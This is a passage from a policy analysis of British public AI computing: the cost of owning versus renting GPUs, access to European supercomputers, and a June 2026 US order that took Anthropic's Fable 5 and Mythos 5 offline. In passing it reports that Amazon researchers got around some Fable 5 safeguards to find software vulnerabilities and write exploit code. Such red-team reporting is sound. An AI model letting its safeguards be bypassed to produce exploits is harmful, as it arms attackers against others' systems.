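The first AIRR machines cost about £46,000 per accelerator, including the building and other equipment, based on the middle of the three published totals. If each accelerator draws 0.9 kilowatts, as at Bristol, five years of electricity at 20 pence per kilowatt-hour costs £7,900. Staff and repairs might add £2,500 per accelerator each year, or £13.6 million a year for a machine the size of Isambard-AI. Over five years, the total is about £66,400 per accelerator.

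Over five years, or 43,800 hours, an accelerator in constant use would cost £1.52 per hour of use. That rises to £1.90 if it is in use 80% of the time and £3.79 if it is in use 40% of the time. The table compares these costs with a range of illustrative rental prices because cloud companies often change their list prices and negotiate large discounts in private.

| Rental price per GPU-hour | Owning is cheaper above this level of use |
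|---|---|
| £1.50 (deep discount) | Never |
| £2.00 | 76% |
| £2.50 | 61% |
| £4.00 | 38% |
| £6.00 (high list price) | 25% |

At a rental price of £2.50, owning an accelerator is cheaper than renting one if it is in use for more than about three of its five years. A busy national machine should reach that level of use, because hundreds of projects share it and need it at different times. A single laboratory that trains a model twice a year would almost certainly not use one that much.

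The result depends on uncertain assumptions. The published cost of the AIRR machines may already include some running costs, in which case the calculation counts them twice. At the lowest published price, £39,000, the break-even level against a £2.50 rental price falls to 54%. Falling rental prices would raise it. If the £2.50 price fell by 20% a year, it would average £1.68 over five years, and owning would be cheaper only above 90% use. Rental prices may not fall that fast while demand exceeds supply, but if they do, a five-year comparison at a fixed price makes owning look better than it is.

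Electricity matters less to the cost of owning than one might expect from the debate about British energy prices. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) puts industrial electricity in Britain at four times the American price. At the American price, the total cost of owning in the calculation above would fall by only 9%.

Khandelwal and colleagues compared prices for a smaller machine in 2024. Buying a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. That works out to 57 cents per GPU-hour for buying and $1.86 for reserving. The purchase price leaves out power and staff, but these would have to cost $90,000 a year for the eight GPUs to make buying as expensive as reserving. A long reservation is poor value for anyone who can house and run a machine, because the customer pays for idle hours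 and doesn't own the machine at the end. Renting saves the most money on short bursts of work.

### Sharing with Europe

Europe already has public supercomputers much larger than Isambard-AI. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership between the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers jointly with host countries. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace-Hopper chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Both machines use the same type of chip, so programs that run on Isambard-AI should need few changes to run on JUPITER.

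Britain joined EuroHPC in May 2024, but its membership covers only research and development that the EU funds through its Horizon Europe programme. Britain did not help buy EuroHPC's supercomputers, so it has no national share of their time. The EU and the host countries divide the hours, and British academics can apply for some of the EU's share in open calls. Eligibility depends on the machine and the call, and applicants compete with researchers from across Europe.

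EuroHPC's AI factories combine a supercomputer suited to AI with training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and researchers. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", one of which is in Britain. An antenna has no large machine of its own but can help local users work remotely on a partner factory's computer. This is useful for a company with a modest project, although British firms may not get the same terms as firms in the EU.

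Some of the British researchers who responded to UKRI had used LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They also reported difficulty moving large datasets and programs between systems, a problem that would be worse across borders. Hospitals may be unable to send patient records abroad at all.

Paying for a guaranteed share would give Britain a stronger position than applying to each call separately. JUPITER's total budget was about €500 million, or roughly £18,000 per accelerator, less than half the cost per accelerator of the first AIRR machines. The totals may cover different things, but the size of the order probably lowered the price. On those figures, a tenth of a similar machine would cost around £43 million and provide 2,400 accelerators. The obstacle is political, because the EU would have to agree to sell a share and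 British ministers would have to spend money on a machine in another country.

In June 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU pool computing capacity with Britain, Canada and other middle-sized powers (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). He was responding to an incident that British supporters of sovereign compute have also used to make their case.

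### The models that disappeared in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

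Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said this order did not follow a transparent and fair process. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger,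 and the government did not give detailed reasons in its original letter.

Keir Starmer's government asked Washington to restore British access. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that any change would probably apply worldwide. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, numbering more than 100 according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

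British users had therefore lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of it. Hazell wrote that British firms had started building on the model. Neither account names a firm or gives the cost. The model had been available for three days, so nobody could have become very dependent on it, and users could go back to the models they had been using the week before.

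The precedent matters more than the damage, because the US government showed that it could withdraw a finished model from its allies within hours. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that US export controls had until then mainly covered chips and other hardware. The government also kept the right to reimpose the licensing rules, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. A cut-off that lasted a year or covered every leading American model would do far more harm.

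### How far a British machine would help

A British supercomputer would not have kept Fable 5 running, but it could run freely available models and any models trained in Britain. Hazell reports that the start-up Cosine, for example, is training a British coding model with support from the Sovereign AI programme and aims to deliver it in late 2026.

How useful this is depends on the gap between those models and the best American ones. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that closing a gap of only a few percentage points is worth the cost of a race. Her argument is persuasive for routine work such as sorting documents, but less so for finding software vulnerabilities, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender missed.

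Ownership helps more against some US decisions than others.

| US decision | Effect on a researcher who rents from a US cloud | Effect on a researcher using a British-owned machine |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a company's hosted model | Loses the model | Also loses it, but can run others locally |
| Stop cloud services to foreign users | Loses the computer at once | Can keep working |
| Block exports of new chips to Britain | May keep access to chips in data centres abroad | Keeps the installed chips, but the operator can't replace or add to them |
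| Block spare parts and software updates | The provider can probably keep the service running from abroad | Can keep working, but the machine slowly deteriorates |

The new supercomputer's general-purpose chips will probably be American designs, as will much of the software that runs on them. Nobody could easily remove GPUs already installed in Britain, but some would fail. If 5% failed each year and the operator could get no replacements, a machine with 15,000 GPUs would have about 11,600 left after five years. It would also gradually fall behind on security fixes and support for new kinds of model. This gradual decline would still be much better than losing all that computing power at once, and it would give the government several years to find other suppliers.

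British chip designs only partly reduce this risk. The US government's foreign direct product rules allow it to control some goods made abroad with American technology or software. Most advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing equipment, so the rules could cover a British company's chip.

A ban on exports to Britain seems unlikely. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, but it exempted Britain and 17 other close partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. However, the June 2026 order made no exception for allies. A government worried about a ban should want its chips delivered early, since an export ban can't stop a machine that is already running. Buying in 2028 for phase 2 will get Britain better chips but leave it exposed to a ban for longer.

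According to Hazell, Narayan, the AI minister, defines sovereignty more modestly, as owning enough of the technology for Britain to make its own choices rather than owning every layer. The new supercomputer fits that aim better than it fits any promise of independence. But the sovereignty argument justifies reserving capacity for essential work, not for ordinary research that could move or pause for three weeks.

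### How quickly other countries have supplied researchers

The United States moved fastest by starting with computers that already existed. In January 2023 a government task force recommended a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing time, data and training. A year later the National Science Foundation began a pilot that combined time on federal supercomputers with contributions from companies, including cloud credits. The pilot was far smaller than the $2.6 billion, six-year programme the task force had asked for.

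Germany and Switzerland each took more than three years to build a large machine. EuroHPC chose Jülich to host JUPITER in June 2022, and the German chancellor inaugurated it in September 2025. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre announced Alps in April 2021 and planned to open it in 2023, but it was not inaugurated until September 2024, a delay about as long as Isambard-AI's.

| Programme | Size | Starting point | Opening | Time taken |
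|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Time on many existing systems | Task force report, January 2023 | January 2024 | 12 months |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 accelerators | Funding confirmed, November 2023 | July 2025 | 20 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Host chosen, June 2022 | September 2025 | 39 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | More than 10,000 | Announced, April 2021 | September 2024 | 41 months |
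| New supercomputer, UK | 10,000 to 15,000 (estimate) | Announced, June 2026 | Early 2028 (phase 1); by March 2030 (phase 2) | About 20 months; up to 45 months |

These timetables are measured from different stages, and JUPITER's is measured from a later one because it already had a host. Even so, the timetable for the full British machine is ordinary for a system of its size. Britain will wait until 2030 mainly because it started later, after cancelling its earlier plans in 2024.

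Switzerland has about nine million people, and Alps gives it roughly 15 times as many accelerators per person as Isambard-AI gives Britain. If the new supercomputer has 15,000 accelerators, it will give Britain less than a fifth as many per person as Alps gives Switzerland, and it will arrive six years after Alps. AI researchers do share Alps with other users, including weather forecasters.

### A combination that would shorten the wait

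Only renting can add a large amount of capacity for British researchers in 2027. Renting 2,000 GPUs from January 2027 to the end of March 2028 would cost about £55 million at £2.50 per GPU-hour, and would add more than a third to the capacity Isambard-AI supplies. AIRR Cloud's planned budget could cover this several times over, so the government needs a signed contract more than new money. It should also open the service to universities, which it left out of the 2026 pilot.

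Short bursts of work, experiments on the newest chips and projects with public data suit the cloud best and should move there. This would free time on Isambard-AI and Zenith for work on medical records and steady, long-running jobs. Researchers whose programs already run on Grace-Hopper chips could apply for time on JUPITER, with help from the British antenna. If Britain could also buy a guaranteed share of a European machine, it would have a second source of public computing, under a different government's control from the American clouds.

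Small additions to existing sites could follow within a year or so. Bristol installed its first, smaller system within months of getting its funding, and UKRI is already spending £76 million on four national machines at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. Some of these have only ordinary processors, but they still help by taking work that does not need a GPU. Many researchers would notice shorter queues for nearby machines sooner than a record-breaking national one. In UKRI's survey, 39% of respondents regularly used regional machines and 36% used their own institution's, compared with 31% for national ones.

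A second large machine would not help much, because even if the government approved it now and built it as quickly as Bristol's, it would open in the summer of 2028, after the planned start of phase 1. The government would do better to protect phase 1 by ordering a block of established accelerators as soon as it has a host, and adding the British chips when they pass their tests. Spending £100 million of the budget for established hardware and the building would buy about 2,200 accelerators at £46,000 each. They would be older than chips bought in 2028, but researchers could start using them two years before the full machine is due.
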